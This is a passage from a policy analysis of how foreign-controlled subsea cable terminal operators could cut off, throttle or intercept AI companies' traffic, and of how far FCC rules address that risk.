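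Much AI traffic may travel in a similar way, because an AI developer that rents a cloud company's computers may often send its data through terminal equipment that the cloud company runs for itself. The amount is hard to estimate because the FCC had still not collected its data by August 2026, as INCOMPAS (2026) complained in a later round of comments.

Suppose the manufacturer sells a spare wavelength to a cloud company. The manufacturer's engineers can cut off the cloud company from their own control room. INCOMPAS noted that a cable owner's contracts can let it suspend or end service to a customer that breaks FCC rules. Some contracts already allow this for breaches of sanctions and export controls. Such a clause would be of little use if the seller couldn't cut off one customer while still serving the rest. Anthropic's claim that a hostile operator could "selectively deny service" is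 therefore right about companies that resell capacity.

A buyer can insist on a contract that forbids slowing or cutting off its traffic. But INCOMPAS itself pointed out that contract terms protect one party if the other breaches them but do not ensure compliance. It was discussing whether cable owners should police their customers, but the same is true for a buyer of capacity, which might win damages long after the outage.

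Some terminal equipment operators have no traffic of their own. INCOMPAS asked the FCC about a company that holds an IRU and hires another company to own and run the terminal equipment. The hired company may have no right to send data over the cable, yet it can switch off everything its client sends. The coalition's phrase "their own traffic" doesn't describe the hired company.

It is less clear whether owners can control traffic on equipment they lease out. The FCC argued that in an emergency they can "view, control, or even stop communications traffic". It supported this with an analogy to old rules that made telephone carriers track payphone calls, which is not engineering evidence. An owner who keeps an administrator's login could do what the FCC fears, but one who hands over the machine and all its passwords may keep little more than legal title.

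Anthropic also wrote that hostile owners could "power down infrastructure supporting AI workloads". They could power down the operator's own transponders, but not the data centre or the repeaters, whose power feed a customer doesn't normally control. If Anthropic meant that a customer's terminal equipment could power down the cable, it was wrong.

### Cutting off a customer and slowing one down

Terminal equipment handles wavelengths and the circuits they carry, while a router handles packets. This difference determines how selective an attacker can be.

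Nokia's *Spectrum sharing in subsea networks*, a technical guide from a maker of terminal equipment, lists the kinds of capacity that cable companies sell. The smallest is a circuit that uses part of a wavelength and carries from a few megabits to tens of gigabits per second. A whole wavelength carries 100 to 800 gigabits per second, and a fibre pair carries tens of terabits per second (one terabit is 1,000 gigabits).

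If a cloud company rents a whole wavelength, the seller can switch off the transponder that serves it. If the company rents only a circuit, the seller can disable the port where that circuit enters the equipment. Neither step needs a router. The seller only has to know which customer uses which port, and it already needs that information for billing.

A transponder cannot separate AI traffic from other traffic, however. A cloud company's wavelength might carry chatbot answers, company email and backups together, and the transponder handles them as one stream of bits, so switching it off cuts off all of them. An attacker who wants to block only one AI developer's packets needs a router or similar equipment on the path and a way to recognise the packets, usually by their addresses. Those addresses may be hidden if the cloud company encrypts the whole stream before handing it over. An operator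 using only terminal equipment can therefore single out "AI workloads" only if those workloads have a circuit to themselves.

With terminal equipment, slowing a customer down is harder than cutting it off. As the signal in an optical channel gets worse, the receiver corrects more errors and the customer still gets the full data rate. Past a certain limit, the correction fails and the channel drops out.

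An operator can set a transponder to a lower rate, but the transponder at the other end of the cable has to match it, so the operator needs control of both ends or help from whoever runs the far one. Because the customer's ports have fixed rates, lowering the transponder's rate would usually cut off some circuits and leave the others at full speed. An operator could also interrupt a channel briefly and repeatedly, which users might experience as slow service, but this would be hard to hide because each interruption would set off an alarm in the customer's own equipment.

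Routers do the throttling in the ordinary sense. Some terminal equipment includes an optical switch that can move a whole wavelength onto a different fibre, but the switch can't separate the packets inside that wavelength. Anthropic's warning of "prioritization, throttling, or routing changes" described a company that runs routers, regardless of what else it runs.

Many companies run both, including the dark fibre customer that Team Telecom described. Licensing terminal equipment would cover such companies if they throttled traffic. It would not cover an internet provider that rents a lit wavelength and throttles traffic with a router at each end, because that provider neither owns nor operates terminal equipment. Throttling is a real danger, but it is a weak reason to license terminal equipment in particular.

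### Neighbours on a shared fibre pair

When several users share one fibre pair, they all depend on the same amplifiers, so the coalition's claim about "their own traffic" raises an engineering problem.

The amplifiers get very little power, because the cable's insulation limits the power feed's voltage. *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018) gives an example of a cable with 200 repeaters about 50 kilometres apart, or some 10,000 kilometres in all. The cable has a resistance of about 1 ohm per kilometre, or 10,000 ohms in total. A supply of voltage V can deliver at most V² ÷ 4R to the repeaters through a resistance R. At 12,000 volts, that is 3,600 watts for the whole crossing, or 18 watts per repeater.

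If the cable has eight fibre pairs, each repeater has 16 amplifiers, which get roughly 1 watt each. About 5% of that comes out as light, so all the wavelengths on a fibre share around 0.05 watts. *Importance of Amplifier Physics in Maximizing the Capacity of Submarine Links* (2018) treats the shortage of power as a hard constraint on how much data a fibre can carry.

Amplifiers on land usually adjust themselves to keep each channel's boost constant, whatever the other channels do. Undersea amplifiers instead keep their total output constant, mainly for reliability and stability, according to Nokia. If one user's light disappears, the remaining channels share the same total output.

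Suppose two companies each use 40 wavelengths on one pair, and the first company's equipment fails. After a few repeaters, each of the second company's wavelengths carries about twice its normal power. Too much power distorts signals in the glass. If the first company instead sends its light at twice the agreed strength, it gets two-thirds of the output, and the second company's share falls from a half to a third, which brings its signals closer to the background noise. Nokia warns that either change can cause outages on some or all of the other wavelengths, depending on how far the power is from its best level.

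So on a shared fibre pair with no safeguards, the coalition's claim would be false, because a company could harm the others on the pair if its equipment broke down. Cable operators have to guard against this whether or not anyone is hostile.

Operators compensate for lost signals partly with dummy light, which is optical noise that carries no data. A device at the landing station fills the unused parts of the spectrum with this noise and adds more when a real signal disappears. Operators used to make these adjustments by hand, which could prolong an outage. Nokia's *Intelligent Power Manager* describes software that detects the loss and inserts the noise automatically, while a person decides when to bring the real signal back.

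Monitoring and filtering deal with a user that sends too much light or uses the wrong wavelengths. The owner of the fibre pair measures the power in each user's band and sets upper and lower limits. If a user's power goes outside those limits, the owner can replace the user's whole band with dummy light until tests show that the user's signal is safe to readmit. An optical switch at the owner's end passes only the wavelengths assigned to each user, and narrow unused gaps separate the bands.

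Ciena's *What is spectrum sharing?* calls such protections absolute requirements and says that vendors have built them in. Ciena and Nokia both sell this equipment, so they have an incentive to emphasize the danger and to say it has been solved. The physics can be checked independently, but the evidence that the safeguards work comes partly from the vendors. Nokia writes about breakdowns and one tenant's mistakes, but a saboteur who knew the limits might be harder to stop than a careless engineer.

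Much also depends on who manages the power, a question that the industry magazine SubTel Forum says open cables have raised. Nokia describes two arrangements. In the cheaper one, a tenant (a user that rents part of the spectrum) plugs its transponders into the fibre owner's terminal equipment, and the owner manages the power for everybody. In the other, the tenant brings a complete terminal with its own source of dummy light and manages the power in its own band, while the owner monitors the whole fibre and steps in if the tenant fails to do so. The industry is still settling on common practice. SubOptic's *Spectrum Sharing Working Group Whitepaper* (2025), written by a working group formed after a 2023 conference, gives advice on what the parties should agree and document.

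Nokia says that on older cables even a small change in one tenant's power can affect neighbouring channels, so the owner has to set tighter limits and leave wider gaps. With new transponders, each channel takes up more of the spectrum, so losing one upsets the power balance more than it used to.

With these safeguards working, a hostile tenant has little power over its neighbours, and the coalition's claim is roughly right again. A hostile owner of the fibre pair is far more dangerous. It runs the switch that every tenant's light passes through, sets the limits, and can replace any tenant's band with dummy light. It could present this as protecting the other users. In the cheaper arrangement, a tenant may lose all its traffic when only a few of its channels have failed, if the two sides haven't agreed the details properly. Anthropic's claim about selective denial is strongest when a company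 rents out part of its fibre and keeps the controls, though the harm is limited to that fibre pair.

### How much capacity AI services need

How badly an AI service would suffer depends on what it sends across the ocean. Text needs surprisingly little capacity. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Assume that a million people are receiving answers at the same moment, each at 100 tokens per second, and that a token takes up 5 bytes. With 8 bits to a byte:

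1,000,000 × 100 × 5 × 8 = 4 billion bits per second, or 4 gigabits per second.

A million people receiving AI answers at once would need 4 gigabits per second, or 1% of a 400-gigabit wavelength. A billion people would need 4 terabits per second, about 0.2% of the world's international bandwidth in 2025.

The figure of 5 bytes per token leaves out the addresses and formatting sent with each message. Many services send text as soon as the model produces it, and if every token travels in a separate message, this extra data can be much bigger than the token. If it adds 200 bytes per token, a million users need 164 gigabits per second instead of 4. Sending several tokens in each message would reduce this.

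Other jobs move far more data. When an AI company releases a new model, it may copy the model's weights to data centres abroad. It may also train one model in several data centres at once, which have to exchange updates during training. The table compares a clear 400-gigabit wavelength with one on which an attacker leaves the AI company only 10 gigabits per second. The assumed sizes are one terabyte (a trillion bytes) for a model file and two terabytes for a full exchange of training updates, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each.

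| Job | Data | At 400 gigabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for a million users, no packaging | 4 gigabits per second | Fits | Fits |
| The same text, 200 bytes of packaging per token | 164 gigabits per second | Fits | About 6% fits |
| Copying a model file | 1 terabyte | 20 seconds | 800 seconds |
| One exchange of training updates | 2 terabytes | 40 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

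Even after the attacker in this example removes 97.5% of the capacity, a text service that packs its data efficiently would still have more than twice what it needs. To leave it short, the attacker would have to remove more than half of what remains, which would be close to switching the customer off. A video streaming service would be easier to disrupt, because a million viewers at 5 megabits per second each need 5 terabits per second, or 13 clear wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second.

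Copying the model takes over 13 minutes instead of 20 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a planned release, which can start a little earlier. It could matter if the company had to replace a faulty model quickly, but the company could keep an older version ready in each data centre.

Throttling could slow training most when the work is split between data centres across an ocean. If each training step took 10 seconds of computing and the data centres exchanged full updates after every step, each exchange would take 40 seconds even on the clear wavelength, so a developer would have little reason to train that way over a link of this size. If they exchanged updates after every 500 steps instead, they would compute for 5,000 seconds before each 40-second exchange. Throttling would lengthen that exchange to 1,600 seconds and the whole run by about 31%. Developers could reduce the delay by compressing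 the updates or by sending them while the computing continues.

A 31% delay would seriously damage an expensive training run without stopping it, so this case fits Anthropic's warning about pushing performance "below workload requirements without complete service denial" better than chatbot text does. The risk is also narrower than Anthropic's wording suggests, because it assumes a developer that trains across an ocean, sends the updates through a hostile company's equipment and has no other route with enough capacity.

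### Delay is a separate problem

Capacity is how much data gets through each second, and delay is how long each piece takes to arrive. A detour can add delay without reducing capacity.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so every extra 1,000 kilometres adds 5 milliseconds each way. A 10,000-kilometre detour adds 100 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user would wait that much longer for the first word, or perhaps 300 milliseconds longer if the connection takes three round trips to set up. The rest of the answer would arrive as fast as before. Few people would notice the delay, because a 500-token answer at 100 tokens per second already takes 5 seconds.

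The extra delay matters more in a spoken conversation, because it recurs at every turn. It can also add up for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps. If an agent makes 200 requests across the ocean, one after another, the same detour adds 20 seconds. That's trivial in a job that takes an hour but annoying in one that should take half a minute.

The detour's extra 100 milliseconds hardly matter for bulk work such as a 40-second exchange of training updates. But a longer round trip can slow a single connection, because the sender limits how much unconfirmed data can be in transit. With a limit of 100 megabytes, one connection can carry 8 gigabits per second when the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, but only 4 when it takes 200. Engineers can avoid this slowdown by raising the limit or opening more connections.

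A hostile router could hold packets for seconds or drop some of them, which would do more harm than a detour. Many senders slow down when packets are lost because they treat the loss as a sign of congestion. This could disrupt even a text service that needs very little capacity. The attacker would again need to run a router on the path, which terminal equipment alone doesn't provide.

### The Red Sea cuts of September 2025

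An accident in the Red Sea in early September 2025 gives some idea of how large cloud services cope when they lose cables. Several cables failed over a single weekend. AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access* named four of them (SMW4, IMEWE, FALCON and Europe India Gateway) and reported that experts thought a commercial ship had probably cut them.

Microsoft kept its traffic flowing by sending it over other routes, but warned of longer delays on some of it and didn't expect the usual times to return soon, according to a copy of its notice on the outage tracker IsDown (2025). Barton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*, that on 6 September, the day the notice gave for the start of the trouble, Microsoft said it was no longer detecting problems with its cloud platform, Azure. The two statements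 are compatible if Azure was working and some of its data was taking longer routes.

Internet users in the region fared worse. The monitoring group NetBlocks found degraded connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan, according to Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025). A global cloud company probably has more spare routes than most national internet providers, which may explain much of the difference.

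Repairs to cables at sea take weeks or longer. Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* (2025) estimated that repairs to the September cuts would take two to six weeks. A break in the PEACE cable that March took about three weeks to fix, which the article described as faster than average. Another cable, AAE-1, returned to service in April after being cut the previous December.

Losing several cables at once is worse than almost anything the operator of one customer's terminal equipment could do, and the lasting effect for Microsoft was extra delay. This is strong evidence against the idea that a hostile reseller on one cable could cripple a large AI service, provided the service has other routes and somebody notices the problem. The evidence is weaker for AI specifically, because the reports describe cloud and internet traffic and don't measure AI services separately.

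Outsiders would have little chance of spotting a modest slowdown on one wavelength, so the customer would have to detect it from its own measurements. Specialists can disagree even about when the loss of several cables began to affect traffic. Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025), an analysis by a company that monitors internet traffic, found no effects that matched the starting time in Microsoft's notice. It also found that other clouds had suffered, although early press coverage had concentrated on Microsoft.

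Most of the incidents in Analysys Mason's figures are accidents, which already give any large company a reason to buy capacity on several cables. That spare capacity also helps against a hostile operator. Controlling its own routing, as Microsoft did, helps too, because the company can then move its traffic without the operator's permission.

The remedies for the two problems differ in other ways. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, stresses timely deployment and repair in the first working group report of its advisory body on cable resilience (ITU, 2026). Faster repair ships help after an anchor strike, but not when an operator has switched off a customer on an undamaged cable. That customer has to find another supplier, which may be quick on a busy route and very slow on a route with few cables.

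A hostile operator could also wait for an accident. Suppose an AI company's main route runs over its cloud provider's own fibre, and its backup is a wavelength from a foreign-controlled reseller. On most days, the reseller could do little harm by switching off the backup. But if an anchor cut the main cable, the reseller could switch off the only remaining route and claim the timing was a coincidence.

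## Can its operator read or alter the traffic?

A customer can notice that its traffic has stopped or slowed, but it can't tell from its own measurements whether somebody copied the data on the way. It has to work out in advance what someone on the path could read, which depends on which machines encrypt and decrypt the data.

### One message, three places to encrypt it

Suppose a program in an Oregon data centre sends the sentence "The merger closes on Friday" to a program in Tokyo. The message passes through a router and terminal equipment at each end.

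The sending program can encrypt the sentence, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web pages. Only the program in Tokyo can then decrypt it. The addresses on the packet stay readable because the routers along the way need them.

The routers at the two data centres can do the encrypting instead. One method, IPsec, has the Oregon router encrypt the whole packet, addresses included, and put it inside a new packet addressed to the router in Tokyo. Another method, MACsec, protects a single link between two devices and leaves little readable except their hardware addresses. *MAC Security in Direct Connect*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says this protection does not extend across a series of links. A device at each junction has to decrypt the data and encrypt it again. A wavelength across the ocean can serve as one link if the terminal equipment passes on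 the router's data unopened.

The terminal equipment can also encrypt everything it sends down the fibre. Someone who taps the fibre then usually sees an unbroken stream of scrambled bits that looks the same whether the channel is busy or idle. But the sentence enters the terminal equipment exactly as the router sent it.

| Only encryption in use | What the terminal equipment's operator can see | What somebody tapping the fibre can see |
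|---|---|---|
| None | The sentence, both computers' addresses, size and timing | The same |
| By the terminal equipment | The sentence, both computers' addresses, size and timing | Usually just that the channel is lit |
| Between routers, with MACsec | Two routers' hardware addresses, size and timing | The same |
| Between routers, with IPsec | Two routers' network addresses, size and timing | The same |
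| By the program, with TLS | Both computers' addresses, size and timing | The same |

Companies can combine these methods. If the program uses TLS and the routers use IPsec, the operator sees only the routers' addresses and would have to defeat both layers to read the sentence.

### Is link encryption enough?

Anthropic told the FCC that link-layer encryption protects data only between the terminal equipment at each end. This is correct when the terminal equipment does the encrypting. Giving the customer sole control of the keys wouldn't protect the data inside that equipment, because the data still enters it unencrypted.

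As a general statement, though, it's wrong. MACsec is link-layer encryption, and a customer can run it on its own routers, with the terminal equipment between them. An outside operator would then handle only encrypted data. If the coalition's letter listed this sentence among Anthropic's errors, the coalition was right to object.

Two of the coalition's members describe arrangements of this kind. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* says the company uses MACsec when traffic between its data centres leaves buildings under its control. According to AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls*, Amazon encrypts traffic between customers' private networks in different regions before it leaves Amazon's secured buildings, and again on links outside the company's physical control. Google Cloud said in April 2025 that encryption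 in transit removes the need to trust the lower layers of the network.

These are the companies' accounts of their own systems, and they contain exceptions. Google doesn't automatically encrypt traffic between rented machines that use external internet addresses. Some older Amazon services still accept unencrypted connections. Microsoft doesn't by default encrypt traffic on ExpressRoute, the private lines it sells between customers' networks and its own. An AI developer that connects its own data centre to a rented one therefore can't assume that a private line is encrypted. Speed is no longer a good reason to leave encryption off, since Amazon offers MACsec encryption on 400-gigabit connections at close to their full rate.

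Encryption described as "end to end" can also stop short of the server that handles the request. When someone opens a web service hosted by Google, the TLS connection often ends at a Google front-end machine, which decrypts the request and forwards it over Google's network under a different layer of encryption. If the front end is in Japan and the AI model is in Oregon, the user's own encryption ends before the request crosses the Pacific, and the request's safety during the crossing depends on Google's encryption.

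### Changing a message

Anthropic's vaguest claim was that an operator might carry out active attacks that encryption can't fully prevent. An operator might, for example, try to change "Friday" to "Monday" in a message to Tokyo. With modern encryption, the sender normally attaches a check value computed from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes even one bit, the check fails and the receiving program rejects the message. Google Cloud says its receivers verify data this way on arrival.

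The operator can still destroy or delay a message it can't read, so with good encryption, an attempt to falsify data amounts to denial of service. Anthropic had already listed that danger separately, so its claim about active attacks is true but adds less than it appears to.

Encryption can also fail while two machines are setting it up. On Amazon's private customer lines, the default MACsec setting lets traffic continue unencrypted if the two ends fail to set up encryption. AWS chose this default to prevent connection problems during setup. A fault or deliberate interference at that stage could therefore expose data while the customer believes the link is protected. A stricter setting stops the traffic instead, which keeps the data secret but causes an outage. Amazon's private lines are not subsea links between its own data centres, and a program using TLS would still be safe, but Anthropic's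 warning lacked a concrete example of this kind.

The two ends must also verify each other's identity. If the Oregon program agrees on a key with an impostor, the impostor can decrypt the message. Google's internal services guard against this by checking each other's credentials, issued by Google's own certificate authority.

### What size and timing reveal

When an AI service sends an encrypted answer piece by piece, the size of each packet can reveal the length of each word. Weiss and colleagues showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that an eavesdropper could use these lengths to infer the topic of 55% of an AI assistant's answers and reconstruct 29% of them. Services can largely prevent this by sending several words together or adding filler of random length. Encryption between routers also makes the pattern harder to see if it mixes thousands of conversations in one stream.

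The operator can learn something from bulk transfers too. A 40-second burst about every 90 minutes between two sites known to house AI chips would suggest that somebody was training a model across both. A company could hide the pattern by sending dummy data in the gaps, but it would have to pay for the extra capacity.

### Operators, fibre owners and intruders

A company that operates terminal equipment can see the most, because it handles the data before the equipment encrypts it. A company that owns the equipment but doesn't operate it can see as much only if it has kept a login.

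The fibre's owner can copy the light, but unless it also runs the terminal equipment, it needs a suitable receiver to turn the light back into data. A state could probably obtain one. Encryption in the customer's terminal equipment defends against this. Anthropic is therefore right to warn about "passive interception" by fibre owners and to limit that warning to unencrypted traffic.

An intruder who reaches the fibre at a landing station sees much the same thing as the fibre's owner. To see what the operator sees, the intruder must also gain control of the terminal equipment and keep it undetected, whereas a hostile operator can work openly in its own building for years. Encryption by the terminal equipment therefore helps protect traffic from fibre owners and intruders on the line, but the customer needs to encrypt its traffic itself to protect it from the company that runs the equipment.

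### Who has intercepted cables

The best-documented interception programmes belong to the United States and Britain. In June 2013 *The Guardian* reported, from documents leaked by the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the British agency GCHQ had attached probes to transatlantic cables where they came ashore, with help from commercial companies under secret agreements. The programme, Tempora, stored the content of communications for up to three days and details, such as who contacted whom, for up to 30 days. Under the American programme Upstream, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects communications with the compelled help of companies that run the internet's main lines.

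A third case resembles Anthropic's scenario more closely. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2013 that the NSA and GCHQ had copied traffic from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Google had not finished encrypting its links. It later described its long-distance network as "only semi-trusted", according to Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices*, and designed its encryption to stop people with access to the line from reading, inserting or changing traffic.

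These cases show that intelligence agencies find cables worth tapping and that a company's cooperation makes it easier, but not that China or Russia has done the same through terminal equipment on a US cable. The public evidence about China mostly concerns other methods. In 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight American communications companies, according to an FCC notice in the Federal Register (2025). The hackers wanted the sort of data that an operator might see, but they got in without owning any part of a cable, so better ownership rules would not have kept them out.

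### The cable to Cuba

Team Telecom's *Recommendation of the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* of 29 November 2022 is the fullest public example of the US government's reasoning about cables that land in a hostile state. It recommended against extending the ARCOS-1 cable to Cojímar, Cuba. The new branch would have been the only working commercial cable running directly between the United States and Cuba.

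Cuba's state telecom monopoly, ETECSA, would have owned the Cuban landing station and controlled the branch from that side. It would also have had exclusive use of the cable and remote access to its traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends the FCC Deny Application*. Team Telecom concluded that the Cuban government could collect any American communications that crossed the branch.

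The committee thought the danger extended beyond messages addressed to Cuba. Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and a false or mistaken announcement can draw in traffic meant for somewhere else. The committee noted that China Telecom's American subsidiary had misrouted US traffic to China many times between 2010 and 2019, and thought ETECSA might do the same. Even with correct announcements, traffic could move onto the Cuban branch if another cable to Latin America or the Caribbean broke.

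The committee also feared that Cuba might share what it collected with China and Russia. China could combine this with data it already held, such as the personal details of 145 million Americans that Chinese military hackers allegedly stole from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Team Telecom judged that ETECSA couldn't be trusted to keep a security agreement. It added a classified annex but said the public reasons were enough. The FCC referred the application to the State Department two days later.

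In its introduction and conclusion, the committee treated all the traffic on the branch as open to collection and did not account for encryption, which overstates what Cuba could have read. The committee's own account of censorship in Cuba shows how encryption limits an operator. Tests by the Cuban news outlet 14ymedio confirmed that ETECSA's mobile service was blocking text messages that contained words such as "democracia", which is possible because a phone company can read ordinary text messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so a censor can't read individual messages and has to block the whole service. During protests in 2020 and 2021, WhatsApp and other platforms became unavailable on ETECSA's networks for several hours.

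This case is extreme because ETECSA would have controlled a landing station, a national network and the only direct route into the country. The owner of one customer's terminal equipment on a shared cable would control much less, and would also need a router to misroute traffic through BGP.

### Recording traffic to read later

An operator could save encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, perhaps with a stolen key. Many systems reduce this risk by using a fresh key for each session, so that someone who steals a computer's long-term key can't use it to decrypt old recordings.

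In the longer term, a large enough quantum computer could break the methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, that most machines have used to agree on a key before exchanging encrypted data. The cipher that then scrambles the data is much less vulnerable, at least with the 256-bit keys that Amazon uses on its links. The urgent job is therefore to replace the key-agreement methods before the data crosses the cable, because a later upgrade can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

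The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for a quantum-resistant replacement, ML-KEM, in August 2024. By April 2025, Google's internal services were combining a quantum-resistant method with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker would have to break both. For outside connections, Google's front-end machines negotiate a method the user's software supports, so users with old software may still be exposed. Amazon advises customers to use ML-KEM when they send it the secret key for a MACsec line. Otherwise, someone who recorded the transfer might later recover the key and decrypt recordings of the line's traffic. In a November 2024 draft plan, NIST proposed disallowing the older methods in 2035, so traffic could remain vulnerable for years.

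Recording everything would be expensive. A full 400-gigabit wavelength carries 50 gigabytes per second, or 4,320 terabytes a day. If storage costs $20 per terabyte, recording one wavelength costs about $86,000 a day, or $32 million a year. A state could afford that for a few wavelengths, but would probably prefer to record only the traffic it wanted. Readable addresses make that traffic easier to pick out, so encryption between routers, which hides them, helps even when the content is already safe.

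A spy could store a one-terabyte file of model weights for $20, and might recognise it in the traffic as a 20-second burst at full speed. But the spy would have to wait for a suitable quantum computer to decrypt it, and by then newer models might have made the stolen one almost worthless. Users' medical records, legal documents and diplomatic work can stay sensitive for decades, so recording traffic to decrypt later is probably a greater threat to an AI company's customers than to its trade secrets.

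### Does the coalition disagree?

In the passages the FCC quotes, the coalition doesn't deny that an operator can read unencrypted traffic. Its argument from separation concerns interference, but copying a customer's data need not affect the traffic. Broadband Breakfast didn't say whether the May letter covered interception.

The coalition would have trouble arguing that the danger is imaginary, because Amazon says links beyond its physical control face "the highest risk". It could more plausibly argue that customers should encrypt their data and needn't care who owns the equipment. That is mostly right for the content of messages. An AI company that encrypts everything before it reaches the terminal equipment, with quantum-resistant key agreement, has little reason to fear that the operator will read its model weights or its users' documents. The operator would still see how much data passed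 and when, and could still discard it.

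## Did existing rules already cover the risk, and may the FCC go further?

Encryption can't stop a hostile operator from slowing or discarding data, so it still matters who runs the terminal equipment. The FCC restricted who could run it in August 2025, five months before Anthropic's letter. Several industry groups argued that those restrictions made a licence for equipment owners unnecessary, and that the FCC had no legal power to require one.

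### What the August 2025 order did

Under the order, the FCC now presumes that it should refuse a new cable licence to a company under a foreign adversary's control. The company needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. The same applies to companies on the Covered List and to those that have lost or failed to get any other FCC approval on security grounds. The FCC's examples included the American subsidiaries of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

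Several companies that the Chinese government ultimately controls already held licences for cables to the United States, and the order did not cancel those licences. The companies must file a yearly report. If they ask to change or renew a licence, the FCC sends the request to the security agencies for review without presuming that it will refuse.

A company can run terminal equipment without applying for a cable licence, so the FCC also restricted what licensees may sell. Section 1.70007(w) of its rules bars a licensee from signing or extending a contract for indefeasible rights of use (IRUs) or leased capacity that would let an adversary-controlled company "install, own, or manage" terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States. The licensee can ask for a waiver, again on clear and convincing evidence.

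NASCA objected that the FCC had no specific findings that such sales were dangerous, since these customers typically can't control the cable. The FCC sided with Team Telecom, which worried about what the customers could do with the traffic they carried.

In July 2025 the coalition told the FCC that the ban would punish a licensee even for an honest mistake about a buyer. The FCC replied that it would not penalise a licensee that had done "substantial due diligence" and reasonably believed the buyer was free of adversary control. This is fair to the seller, but a buyer that hides its owners well enough can still get the fibre.

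The order's other security measures mostly concern the cable owner's own operations. According to the FCC's official summary, applicants for a licence must certify that the cable will not use anything on the Covered List. Applicants and licensees must certify that they have plans for cyber and physical security. Applicants must also say whether they use service providers under a foreign adversary's control. This last requirement partly addresses Anthropic's concern about outside firms with remote access, but it only makes cable owners disclose such firms and does not ban them.

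Much of this was not yet in force when the coalition wrote its letter in May 2026. The rules on security plans, Covered List certificates and disclosure in applications took effect on 8 July 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026). That notice does not list the contract ban among the delayed rules, so the ban had apparently applied since 26 November 2025. Microsoft complained that the FCC had proposed to go further before anyone could see whether the ban worked. The complaint about timing was reasonable, but some of the ban's limits are clear from its wording.

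### One fibre pair, sold twice

Suppose that in February 2026 a licensed cable owner sells a dark fibre pair to a network company in Virginia under a 15-year IRU. The cable has 24 pairs, so the Virginia company has about 4% of the fibre and needs no licence. In April it resells a quarter of the pair's spectrum to a company in Singapore, which installs its own terminal equipment in a Los Angeles data centre. The Singapore company counts as adversary-controlled because a Chinese state-owned firm holds 12% of it, above the FCC's 10% threshold.

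The ban binds only licensees, such as the cable owner. It would have stopped the owner from selling the spectrum directly to the Singapore company, but the owner legally sold it to an American company in Virginia, which was free to resell it. The FCC acknowledged this limit in its draft order of June 2026, writing that it had adopted the rule to restrict licensees "but not their customers".

The FCC might still have a case against the cable owner if the owner knew about the resale in February. The rule forbids a contract that "would give" an adversary-controlled company the ability to install equipment, and it doesn't require that company to sign the contract. An owner that had checked its buyer and knew nothing of the resale would have a good defence.

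The same wording leaves other ways around the ban. The table applies it to several deals made after it took effect.

| Deal | Does the contract ban stop it? |
|---|---|
| The cable owner sells dark fibre to the Singapore company, which attaches its own equipment | Yes, unless the FCC grants a waiver |
| The cable owner sells the Singapore company lit capacity and runs the equipment itself | No |
| The Virginia company resells spectrum to the Singapore company | No |
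| The Virginia company leases its terminal equipment from the Singapore company | No |
| The Chinese state-owned firm buys 12% of the Virginia company | No, until the Virginia company wants to extend its contract |

The sale of lit capacity is the least worrying of these, because the Singapore company would not control any equipment. In the last three deals, an adversary-controlled company owns or runs terminal equipment without contracting with a licensee.

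The other 2025 rules don't cover the resale either. The Covered List concerns who makes or supplies equipment and services, so the Singapore company could comply by buying American transponders. The cable owner's security plan protects the owner's own systems. The Telecommunications Industry Association argued that disclosure of service providers would let the FCC examine terminal equipment through normal applications, but the Singapore company is a customer's customer and may appear years after the cable owner applied for its licence.

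The FCC also tightened its yearly reporting requirements for cable capacity. Licensees and telecom carriers now have to say whether they have sold or leased any fibre pairs or spectrum, and who manages what they sold. The cable owner would therefore have to tell the FCC about its sale to the Virginia company. The Virginia company would have to report the next sale only if it was a carrier or a licensee.

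INCOMPAS, Microsoft and the cable company Crosslake Fiber USA were therefore right that the FCC had dealt with direct sales, but wrong that it had dealt with the whole risk. *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime*, by the law firm Akin, describes the new licence as closing a loophole that let some companies effectively operate a cable without review. In the example, the Singapore company would need a licence for its new equipment, and the blanket licence would exclude it.

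The size of the loophole is unknown. The FCC wrote that "there are and could be multiple entities" in the resale market that pose a significant risk, but it named none of them. The loophole also stayed open after the vote to close it, because the FCC (2026) delayed the licensing requirement indefinitely when it published the final rules on 27 July 2026.

### Contracts signed before the ban

The ban does not cancel existing contracts. If the cable owner had sold fibre directly to the Singapore company in 2020 under a 15-year IRU, the Singapore company could keep its equipment until 2035, but the cable owner could not then extend the contract without a waiver.

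Crosslake argued that this made a licence unnecessary, telling the FCC that the risk from old contracts "is isolated and will continue to diminish" as they end. The risk from direct sales will diminish, but that could take a long time. A 20-year contract signed the day before the ban took effect would run until November 2045. The risk may also be isolated, but Crosslake gave no count of such contracts in the quoted passage, and the FCC had no count either.

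Resale also weakens the argument, because new adversary-controlled operators can enter while the old contracts run out. The FCC's main answer to the industry was that many owners and operators of terminal equipment are not licensees, so a rule that covers only licensees can't control them.

However, the new licence does not remove old equipment either. In its draft order, the FCC let adversary-controlled companies keep what they already had, provided they filed a yearly report. The FCC gained a way to find out about these companies and a licence it could revoke. This is an advantage over waiting, especially if a company starts to misbehave. But the change is much smaller than one might expect from Anthropic's argument for denying adversaries the opportunity, since a company already on the cable would keep that opportunity.

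### NTIA's middle course

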